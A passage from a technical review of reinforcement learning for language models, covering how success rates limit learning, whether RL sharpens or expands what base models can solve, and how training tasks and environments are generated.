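Without the penalty, the formula for π* no longer applies, and any policy that always succeeds is optimal. But training still has to find such a policy. The policy gradient weights each response by its current probability, so a correct response with a tiny probability contributes little on average. In a finite sample, it usually contributes nothing because it is never drawn.

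### How many attempts a success takes

The working limit therefore depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains a success with probability

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

If the model solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the probability is

1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%

At a success rate of 0.1%, the first correct response takes about 1,000 attempts on average, or 63 groups of 16. The R1 run without demonstrations went through its questions only about 1.6 times, or roughly 26 attempts per question. If the success rate on a question stayed at 0.1%, the chance of even one correct response during the whole run would have been less than 3%.

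When all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, they have the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore uses only groups with at least one success and one failure, a rule it takes from an earlier method called DAPO. This avoids useless updates, but the compute used to generate the discarded attempts is still wasted. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the lack of successful attempts on difficult questions as a critical challenge for methods that score only outcomes. Developers can reduce the waste by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty.

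Training could in principle learn from groups in which every attempt fails. The basic policy-gradient method that Xiong and colleagues tested scores each wrong answer −1, so it makes all 16 attempts in such a group less likely. They found that this can significantly harm the model, and that much of GRPO's advantage over the basic method comes from ignoring these groups. One plausible reason is that wrong responses vastly outnumber right ones, so making 16 wrong responses less likely doesn't show which responses should become more likely.

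Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned the sampling limit into a theorem. They define a coverage coefficient

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

which is roughly the number of responses someone has to draw from the reference model before a good one appears by chance. They prove that an algorithm must draw on the order of min(C, exp(R_max/β)) samples, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A method that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can greatly reduce the number that need scoring, but not the number the model has to generate. The proof covers a simplified class of models, similar to a network in which only the last layer changes, and algorithms that use the model by sampling from it.

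Foster and colleagues also show that exploring step by step can take much less computation under additional assumptions. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10 billion tries on average. If a verifier could check every step and the model could resume from the last correct one, it would need about 100 tries at individual steps to finish. However, few tasks have a reliable check for every step.

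### How little a score conveys

A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The average is lower when one outcome is much more likely than the other. For a success rate of p, the average in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits |

When only 0.1% of attempts succeed, a success carries about 10 bits of information and a failure only about 0.001. In *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' comments on this subject, Rishabh Agarwal argues that a rare success should change the model more than a common one. GRPO's advantages do this to some extent by giving a single success in 16 attempts a weight of 3.87.

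Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information a whole training run supplies, assuming one bit per attempt. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each would supply about 320,000 bits. The R1 run's 5.3 million attempts would supply 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Supervised learning gets a signal from every token, so when attempts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token.

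If reinforcement learning supplies as little information as this estimate suggests, a small number of parameters should be able to store it. The company tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of additional parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training 3 million additional parameters was enough to match the results of training the whole model. This result fits the estimate but doesn't measure how much information the model absorbed.

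The low figure is hard to reconcile with gains as large as R1's unless those bits are unusually useful. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that they are, because the score measures exactly what the developer wants, while most of the information in pretraining text concerns details that don't affect whether the model completes a given task. According to the post, though, reinforcement learning works only if the model already has a reasonable success rate. Selecting a behaviour that the model shows once in a thousand attempts takes about 10 bits, whereas learning a language from scratch takes vastly more. The post describes mid-training as the way to bring a model to that success rate.

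The one-bit ceiling applies only when attempts are scored pass/fail. In *sft v rl*, Susan Zhang points out that scores for intermediate steps can supply more information as an attempt gets longer. An agent can also use detailed feedback, such as a compiler's error message, while it is still working on the task.

### How repeated rounds could move the limit

The success rates above change as the model trains. How far they can rise on a single task depends partly on whether the reference model changes too. If it doesn't, the penalty keeps pulling the model back toward it. Mroueh derives a formula for how the success rate under GRPO changes from one round to the next, assuming each round reaches its optimum. With a starting rate of 5% and β = 1, the rate rises to 84% after one round, then falls and settles at about 31%. Much weaker penalties, which are common in practice, would let it settle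 close to 100%.

If developers replace the reference model with the latest version after each round, as the R1 team did every 400 steps, the gains can accumulate. Under the formula for π*, each round multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β), so n rounds multiply them by e^(n/β). A response with zero probability stays at zero, and if no sampled attempt at a task succeeds, there is still no success to amplify.

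Repeated rounds could do more than this because the tasks share a model. The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt independently. In a real network, the same parameters affect all of these probabilities, so practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones. If the rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains a success rises from 1.6% to 15%. Training can then reinforce those successes directly, and if the rate reaches 5%, most groups will contain one. The same process could then begin on even harder problems that the original model would almost never have solved.

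Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment fits this pattern. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J solved less than 1% of two-digit additions. After 16 rounds of STaR, it solved 89.5% of a mixture of additions with one to five digits. But the hints probably contributed to this improvement. Zelikman and colleagues added them because, without them, the model eventually stopped solving new training problems.

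Later rounds can bring less benefit or do harm. Singh and colleagues found that improvement slowed after a couple of rounds, possibly because their models had started overfitting a small set of problems. Finite sampling can also make responses less varied, even though the ideal optimum preserves the relative frequencies of correct responses. If a rare correct method doesn't appear in a group of sampled responses, training can reinforce only the common methods that do, which makes the rare one less likely to appear in the next round. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that training can eliminate rare correct solutions. Repeated rounds can therefore expand or shrink the set of problems a model solves, and researchers have to determine by experiment which effect is larger.

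## Whether reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model could not

Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others think it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, which they call expansion. If only sharpening occurs, the base model could have written every rollout, and the only new information is the verifier's record of which attempts succeeded.

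The usual test compares pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If the trained model leads only at small k, it has become more reliable. If it still leads at k = 128 or 256, it solves some problems that the base model failed to solve in that many attempts.

### Evidence for sharpening

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their lead shrank as k grew, and the range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training went on. Perplexity measurements suggested that the base models could already write the trained models' solutions. The team also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, which performed about equally and all fell well short of what the base model could solve with many attempts. Distillation did better on this measure because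 it gave the student new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model is tested on 100 problems. It solves 50 of them on 5% of attempts each and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 30 of those 50 on 90% of attempts each and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 rises from 2.5% to 27%, while its pass@256 falls from 50% to 30%.

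In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ordinary RLVR while testing a method of their own. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's pass@1 rose from 9.2% to 12.4%, but its pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

Wu and colleagues tracked which verified solutions a model keeps, gains and loses during training. They found that a model can become more reliable while losing access to some correct solutions. In some of the trained models, average uncertainty about the next token rose while the final answers became less varied. A model can therefore phrase its reasoning in more ways and still reach fewer different answers, so varied wording is weak evidence that it is exploring.

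Experiments on models trained from scratch support the same conclusion. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that a penalised optimum can only rescale the base model's probabilities, and they therefore describe GRPO as "a conservative reweighting scheme". They tested this with 45-million-parameter models on puzzles that combine letter substitution with rotation, like those of Zhao and colleagues.

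A model pretrained on one-step and two-step puzzles scored 0% on three-step puzzles both before and after GRPO. A model that had seen each operation only paired with itself also scored 0% on mixed pairs before and after GRPO. When mixed pairs made up 2.5% of pretraining, the model got 75% of them right before GRPO, which added up to 10 points. The only model that improved from 0% was pretrained on two-step and three-step puzzles. GRPO on one-step puzzles raised its score on them from 0% to about 6%, presumably because a single step is part of every longer puzzle.

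These failures are real, but the test was severe. GRPO used only 1,000 training examples, and training on just two puzzle lengths does little to favor a rule that works for any length.

### Solved already, or nearly

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 29 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

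| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems. But it already succeeded on almost a quarter of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. Even a model with a 5% success rate would have a 96% chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts. The result shows that reinforcement learning fixed some near misses on an easy benchmark, but not what it does on problems that the base model almost never solves.

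Du and colleagues also found that some of the apparent improvement was in formatting. For a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they counted correct answers in the required format separately from correct answers in any format.

| | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short training run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

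Accuracy more than tripled under the stricter count, which matched the training reward and required answer tags, but barely moved when correct answers in any format counted. In one problem about DVDs, the base model worked out the right answer, 7, but lost the point under the stricter count because it left out the tags. Reasoning improved when the team trained for 2,000 more steps, with accuracy in any format rising from 30% to 40.8%. Formatting changed first and reasoning more slowly, so a short run is likely to look like pure sharpening even if a longer one would improve reasoning.

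Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect to training. In another of the team's comparisons, adding examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% that the trained model reached without them. On the harder MATH-500, examples recovered only about a third of the gain from training.

### A few hundred borrowed tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues at Meituan and two universities (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) traced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning to a small share of the tokens in a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%,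 recovering 90.5% of the gain.

One problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. In the team's printed example, the base model overlooks this overlap, while the trained model and the mixture both check for it.

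The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's tokens at later positions added another 5.2 points to pass@1. Most of this extra benefit disappeared when the base model's own most likely token was used at those positions instead.

The share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. The base model wrote 96% of the text in the mixed responses, but these averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. At each of those positions the base model ranked another token higher, so it gave the borrowed token a probability of at most one half. Its chance of making all 250 choices unaided is therefore at most 0.5^250, or less than one in 10^75. It can still reach a correct answer by other routes, and it solved 30% of the problems within 16 attempts.

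The study also tested sharpening directly, without training, by using power sampling. This method draws responses in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 points for three base models but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning evidently does more than favour the base model's most likely responses, because the verifier rewards correct ones. However, the sampling procedure may explain part of the failure on AIME, where it left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling.

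The experiment supports the view that training makes a model lose solutions. The mixture used the trained model's choices at a few points and the base model's everywhere else. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture kept most of the trained model's accuracy and preserved more of the base model's variety than the trained model did.

### Rewards that carry no information

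If random rewards raise a model's scores, the improvement can't come from learning which answers are correct. Earlier work had found such gains in Qwen models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) investigated when these gains occur by giving every response a random reward between 0 and 1 and varying the prompts.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks when it was trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it was trained on 10,000 varied user requests, it improved very little on one benchmark and got worse on the other. Olmo 3 did not benefit in either case. With the 100 mathematics problems, the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, but only slightly on general knowledge and instruction following. With the 10,000 user requests, all three scores collapsed after about 400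 steps.

Clay and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so rewards given by chance go to those answers most often. Repetition on a narrow set of prompts then makes the model more certain of what it already tended to say, which helps if it was usually right and hurts otherwise.

The explanation is incomplete, because frequent answers also receive low scores more often. If the average score is the same for every response, the expected policy gradient is that average multiplied by

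Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Random rewards should therefore cause no net change in the model on average. The drift has to come from chance in finite samples or from features of the algorithm that the basic formula omits, such as GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move.

Whatever the mechanism behind the Qwen result, a rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the verifier. A run with random rewards is a useful control. The Olmo result shows that gains from random rewards are not typical of language models.

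### What pass@k can and cannot show

Large values of k give a model many chances to be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 guesses and a 63% chance within 1,000. Models don't guess uniformly, but base models probably benefit more from luck at large k, because their final answers vary more. Luck can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes a good set of tests.

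The choice of k can also decide the verdict. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 10%.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 128 | 1.3% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

An evaluator would report expansion after 128 attempts but sharpening after 100,000. Either conclusion holds only for a stated number of attempts, because every response that the sampling rules allow has some probability, and any base model would therefore eventually solve any problem whose solution fits within its output limit. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.2%.

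Giving both models the same number of attempts can also give the trained model more compute. In the token-replacement study, its responses averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the base model, so a comparison at equal compute would allow the base model about twice as many attempts.

These problems mostly make the base model's apparent ability depend on details of the test. A more basic problem is that pass@k at large k hides large practical differences between models. If one model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and another solves it half the time, both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. With a verifier, the weaker model needs 500 times as many attempts on average, and without one, nobody could pick out its one correct answer from the 999 wrong ones.

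The difference grows when a model must solve several problems in a row. If a job consists of ten such problems, with no check until the end, the stronger model completes it about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10) and the weaker one once in 10^30 (0.001^10). No realistic number of attempts would let the weaker model finish the job, so sharpening on the individual problems in effect expands what the model can do on the whole job. This matters most for agents, whose tasks can take hundreds of steps.

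### Evidence for expansion

The studies that report expansion mostly use tasks that pretraining covers thinly. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) discusses two of them. *ProRL* (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model did badly. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn to combine functions. After reinforcement learning, the models handled combinations that were absent from training and that the base model could not manage.

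Four of the eight people who wrote *ProRL* also worked on the opposing paper by Wu and colleagues, about the limits of reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' result on combining functions seems to contradict that of Ni and colleagues, whose models never learned mixed pairs of operations. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues started from a language model with broad pretraining, which will have included many other examples of people combining steps, while Ni and colleagues' models were trained only on the puzzles.

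Cai and colleagues' curriculum method is a more recent attempt to expand what a model can solve in ordinary mathematics. In each of three rounds, the model first makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows which ones it rarely or never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions for 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the model is fine-tuned on them. Finally, GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen so that enough attempts succeed for it to learn from.

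Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts per problem, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The same counts imply that the curriculum models failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved.

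The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the paper's title suggests. The method includes teacher-written solutions in every round, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues don't report a run that uses the curriculum without the teacher, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, whereas the token-replacement study measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model distilled for reasoning, got 0% on AIME 2024. A short output limit could produce such scores by cutting answers off, but the paper doesn't report one. If that was the cause, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

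The published figures don't quite agree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply that the base model left 53 problems unsolved, but the paper counts 86. The trained Qwen2.5-7B has a pass@1 on MATH-500 of 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. The pass@256 gains are large enough to take seriously, but the count of 226 newly solved problems is less dependable.

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from pass/fail rewards and that more detailed rewards can teach behaviour the base model lacks. They first trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only attempts that contained it.

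| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% when it received partial credit for text close to the quotation. Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, the same equation with 117 solutions. A pass/fail reward raised its success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. A reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

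The difference in learning speed is striking, but it doesn't show expansion as Yue and colleagues measure it, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time already has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. When the base model's success rate was too low to detect, the detailed reward also failed. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the team had trained to avoid the answer 117 never gave that answer. That version's average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for passing all five steps or for answering 118, so it relearned much of the method. The reward also relied on a judge that had the solution to this one problem, and developers rarely have such a judge for a new task.

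### An experiment with known pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to settle the dispute by controlling all of a model's training data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem starts as a graph in which some quantities depend on others, and a program turns the graph into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. The number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, sets the difficulty. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations.

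A response counted as correct only if the final answer and every required step were right. This removes most of the luck that affects other pass@k results. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

| Operations in the test | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solved almost all within 128 attempts | Better pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
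| 11–14 | Solved some within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Solved almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by as much as 42% when the model trained on problems it usually failed but sometimes solved. Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations brought little progress because the model could already solve them, and training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little because it almost never succeeded.

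The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the best evidence for expansion in any of these studies, because neither pretraining nor the reinforcement learning that produced the gain included problems in that range. The model first became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and this carried over to longer ones it had hardly ever solved. Sharpening at one level of difficulty therefore produced expansion at the next, as one would expect when the model uses the same parameters for both.

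The gain also depended on pretraining. The team kept reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied how many of the harder problems pretraining contained. The gain was largest when those problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, with pass@128 rising more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It shrank when pretraining covered the harder problems more thoroughly, since the model had less left to learn.

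To test new contexts, the team pretrained models on zoo problems of every length and varied the small share of two-operation school problems in the data. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts equally, at all lengths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to learn the school context. At 1%, they learned it well, on problems of up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%.

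Half of the reinforcement learning data came from the new context, so this was practice on a thinly covered subject rather than transfer without practice. When the team kept school problems at 1% of the pretraining data but made them 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data, the models improved very little on them. When school problems made up 10% of the reinforcement learning data, pass@128 rose by over 76 points.

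The 1% figure isn't a general threshold either. In another version, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in all lengths, and the models improved on them even when reinforcement learning included no school problems. The content of the examples evidently mattered as well as their number. Correct solutions to the longer school problems also had structures less like those of the zoo problems, which suggests that the models weren't simply copying patterns with the nouns changed.

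### Whether the result carries over to large models

Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two views are compatible. They argue that studies find only sharpening when they test mathematics and programming that pretraining covers well, and find expansion when they test unfamiliar tasks at a suitable difficulty. This fits much of the evidence, and explains why the 29 GSM8K problems were within the base model's reach and why *ProRL* found its gains on tasks where the base model was weak. It may also explain why Ni and colleagues' models never reached three steps. Those models had seen only two lengths and trained on 1,000 examples, whereas the word-problem model had seen nine lengths and trained on about 200 times as many examples.

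The controlled experiment explains the results that started the dispute less well. Its small model showed no gain in pass@128 on familiar problems because it already solved almost all of them, leaving no room to improve. On competition mathematics, however, the base models in Cai and colleagues' tests had plenty of room, solving between 10% and 53% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama's from 20% to 10%. Room to improve can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. The benchmark also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Nor does the controlled experiment explain why training so often loses solutions that the base model had.

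The missing factor could be whether the training problems were at the edge of each model's competence. That is plausible but hard to test after the fact, because the explanation becomes circular if researchers decide that the difficulty was right only because the model improved. To avoid this, they would have to measure the base model's success rate on the training problems first and then predict where pass@k will rise.

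"Expansion" also has a narrow meaning in the controlled experiment. The longer problems used the same four arithmetic operations and solution format as the pretraining data. The model learned to solve problems with more steps, but none required a new kind of step. This ability may still be most of what matters in practice, because much difficult work consists of familiar steps in a long and unfamiliar order. The result gives less reason to expect that reinforcement learning will invent a technique when the base model has none of the parts.

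The 1% figure is the least likely to carry over. In the experiment, it amounted to 100 million tokens on one very simple type of problem. For a model with 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 1% would be 150 billion tokens, and few specialised subjects have anywhere near that much text. Large models may already have enough data for many rare tasks if the absolute amount matters, but they have enough for very few if the proportion matters. The study used only one model size and one corpus size, so it can't show which matters.

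For larger models, the evidence on balance suggests that short runs on familiar mathematics mostly make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and sometimes lose solutions that the base model finds when sampled many times. It is less certain whether long runs on well-chosen tasks expand what a model can solve much further. Apart from Yue and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues' work, the experiments with detailed results here used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The GRPO run in the token-replacement study lasted 460 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1 run without demonstrations. Du and colleagues found that reasoning improves later than formatting, which is some reason to think that short runs understate what longer ones can do.

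Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This takes a lot of sampling. Cai and colleagues' collection had 1,948 training problems, so making 256 attempts per problem under each of three random seeds would take up to 1.5 million attempts per round. A fixed collection also runs out of hard enough problems quickly. Before training, 837 of those problems either took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than eight attempts on average or went unsolved. After three rounds, only 165 were still that hard.

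## Making tasks and environments to train on

Once a model has mastered a fixed set of problems, further training requires new ones. Reinforcement learning produces attempts at tasks, but a person or a program has to create the tasks. For an agent, each task also needs a working environment and a way to check whether the agent succeeded.

### Why the choice of tasks matters so much

The policy gradient is an average over the prompts in the training set. The algorithm determines how strongly to reinforce each response, but if no task involves cancelling an order, no rollout will contain an attempt to cancel one. Practice on tasks in the set can still carry over to related tasks outside it, as it did with the longer arithmetic problems in the edge-of-competence experiment.

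Changing the training tasks can make a large difference, although changing the algorithm made little in Yue and colleagues' comparison of six. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the retail part of τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customers' orders and returns. General tasks written in advance raised the model's success rate from 66.4% to 69.0%, while tasks aimed at its own mistakes raised it to 74.9%. When the model first went through supervised fine-tuning, which brought it to 74.3%, the general tasks lowered its score to 68.1% and the targeted ones raised it to 78.1%, a gap of ten points. These results come from only one small model in one domain.

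The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to make environments. Symbolic synthesis produces code that runs the environment and checks the result. Neural synthesis trains a network to predict the environment's response, such as what a web page would show after a click. Code is more reliable, but a network can in principle simulate situations that nobody has programmed. Most of the training tasks described below use code.

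### From a repository to a training task

The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. KAT-Coder-V2 is a coding agent from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Its team chose five domains: software repair, web design, command-line work, web search, and general coding and instruction following. Software repair suits automation because a public repository often contains a fault, its repair, and tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code.

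The AutoBuilder system searches active repositories for past code changes that also altered the unit tests. One agent then installs the old code's dependencies, a second configures the build, and a third runs the tests. They keep fixing the setup until the code compiles and the tests run.

Next, a language model reads the change, the related bug report and the surrounding code, and writes the kind of request a user might make. The request has to explain what the user wants without revealing how the original programmer did it.

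Finally, AutoBuilder runs the tests on the repaired code. It keeps a task only if every test that failed before the repair now passes, and every test that passed before still does. Suppose 3 of a project's 200 tests fail because a date function breaks on 29 February. AutoBuilder keeps the task if the repair makes those 3 pass and the other 197 still pass.

AutoBuilder produced 30,000 verified tasks from more than 8,000 repositories, on average fewer than four per repository. The team used its pool to build a reinforcement learning set of over 100,000 samples, partly by rewriting the request for each code change in several ways, from expert instructions to vague complaints. It also varied the harness. This variation is sensible because Gu and colleagues' agents coped badly with renamed actions, but it means the set contains fewer distinct problems than samples.

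### Filtering by pass rate

A task that the model always solves or never solves gives GRPO no difference in reward to learn from, so developers measure pass rates before training. For its web search tasks, the KAT team sampled eight attempts per question and discarded questions where all eight attempts failed or all eight succeeded.

Eight attempts are too few to identify tasks at the edge of the model's competence. A task that the model solves 2% of the time will usually show no successes, so the filter discards it. With 128 attempts, the filter would rarely discard such a task, but the test would take 16 times as much compute.

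Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use environments. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with no successes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, since they may become learnable later, and retiring tasks once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

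A task the model solves 70% of the time is still informative. By the entropy formula, each attempt conveys 0.88 bits, about three times as much as at 5%. The better argument for retiring the task is that the model has less left to gain from it, and further practice may make it lose its rarer solutions.

The KAT team judged the difficulty of software tasks by how much a stronger closed model struggled with them, and kept the tasks that made it reflect at length or revise its work. This does not measure the trained model's own pass rate, so some of the chosen tasks may be too hard for that model.

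### Tasks from a definition and tasks from failures

Many subjects have no equivalent of a repository with tests. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from only a written description of the task and its input and output formats. GPT-4o retrieved relevant passages, wrote 500 questions, and answered each several times. The most common answer to each question was treated as correct. The model to be trained then tried the questions, and GPT-4o wrote harder versions of those the model solved and easier versions of those it missed. The team kept 500 questions that the model solved rarely but at least once.

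Training on these questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training on 500 human-written questions gave 91.2%, and training on all 7,473 gave 92.1%. Part of the gain may come from formatting, as Du and colleagues found with similar models. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading, synthetic questions again matched the same number of human-written ones (53.4% against 53.3%), but the full human-written set gave 58.1%.

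The difficulty steps helped modestly. Without the rewriting, scores fell by 1 to 3 points on four benchmarks, and choosing the easiest or hardest questions instead lowered them by at most about 2 points. The base model mattered more, since Llama 3.2 3B did not improve with either synthetic or human questions.

SENTINEL changes its tasks during training. At regular intervals, a language model compares failed attempts with the correct actions and looks for recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong size of a product. A second model writes up to ten new tasks that provoke the same mistake, perhaps with several near-identical products in one order. The system first runs a valid sequence of actions, then writes a customer request to fit it, so every task has at least one solution.

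This keeps the training tasks close to what the model gets wrong, but only if the mistake appears in a rollout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare situations may never appear in one. Their description of the method is also inconsistent. In the main text, the system builds new sequences of actions, but in the printed prompt, it receives the correct actions from a failed task and only has to write a new request that leads to them. If the prompt is accurate, the tasks vary more in wording than in what the agent has to do.

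### Self-play and repetition

In self-play, a model sets its own problems. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, analyse a method called R-Zero, which makes two copies of a base model. A Challenger writes questions, and a Solver answers each one K times. The Challenger's reward depends on how far the Solver agrees with itself:

s = (number of answers in the largest matching group) / K

reward = min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

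The first term is highest when half the answers agree, which is supposed to indicate a question of the right difficulty. The Solver then trains on the questions, using its own most common answer to each as the answer key.

Nothing outside this loop checks the answers. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer half the time and the right one 40% of the time, the Challenger gets the highest reward for the question and the Solver learns the wrong answer. This kind of self-play can make a model more consistent, which helps where the model is usually right, but it lacks the evidence from a verifier that made ordinary rollouts informative.

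Generated questions can also become repetitive. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. During training, the questions increasingly resembled earlier ones and required the same reasoning, even though the falling penalty suggested growing variety. The Challenger could avoid the penalty by returning to an old topic in a later batch, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. R-Zero's scores typically stopped improving or fell after three rounds.

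Li, He and colleagues stored past questions and penalised new ones that resembled them. To compare the reasoning instead of the wording, they had another model translate each question into a short Python program and measured how similar the programs were. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
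| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

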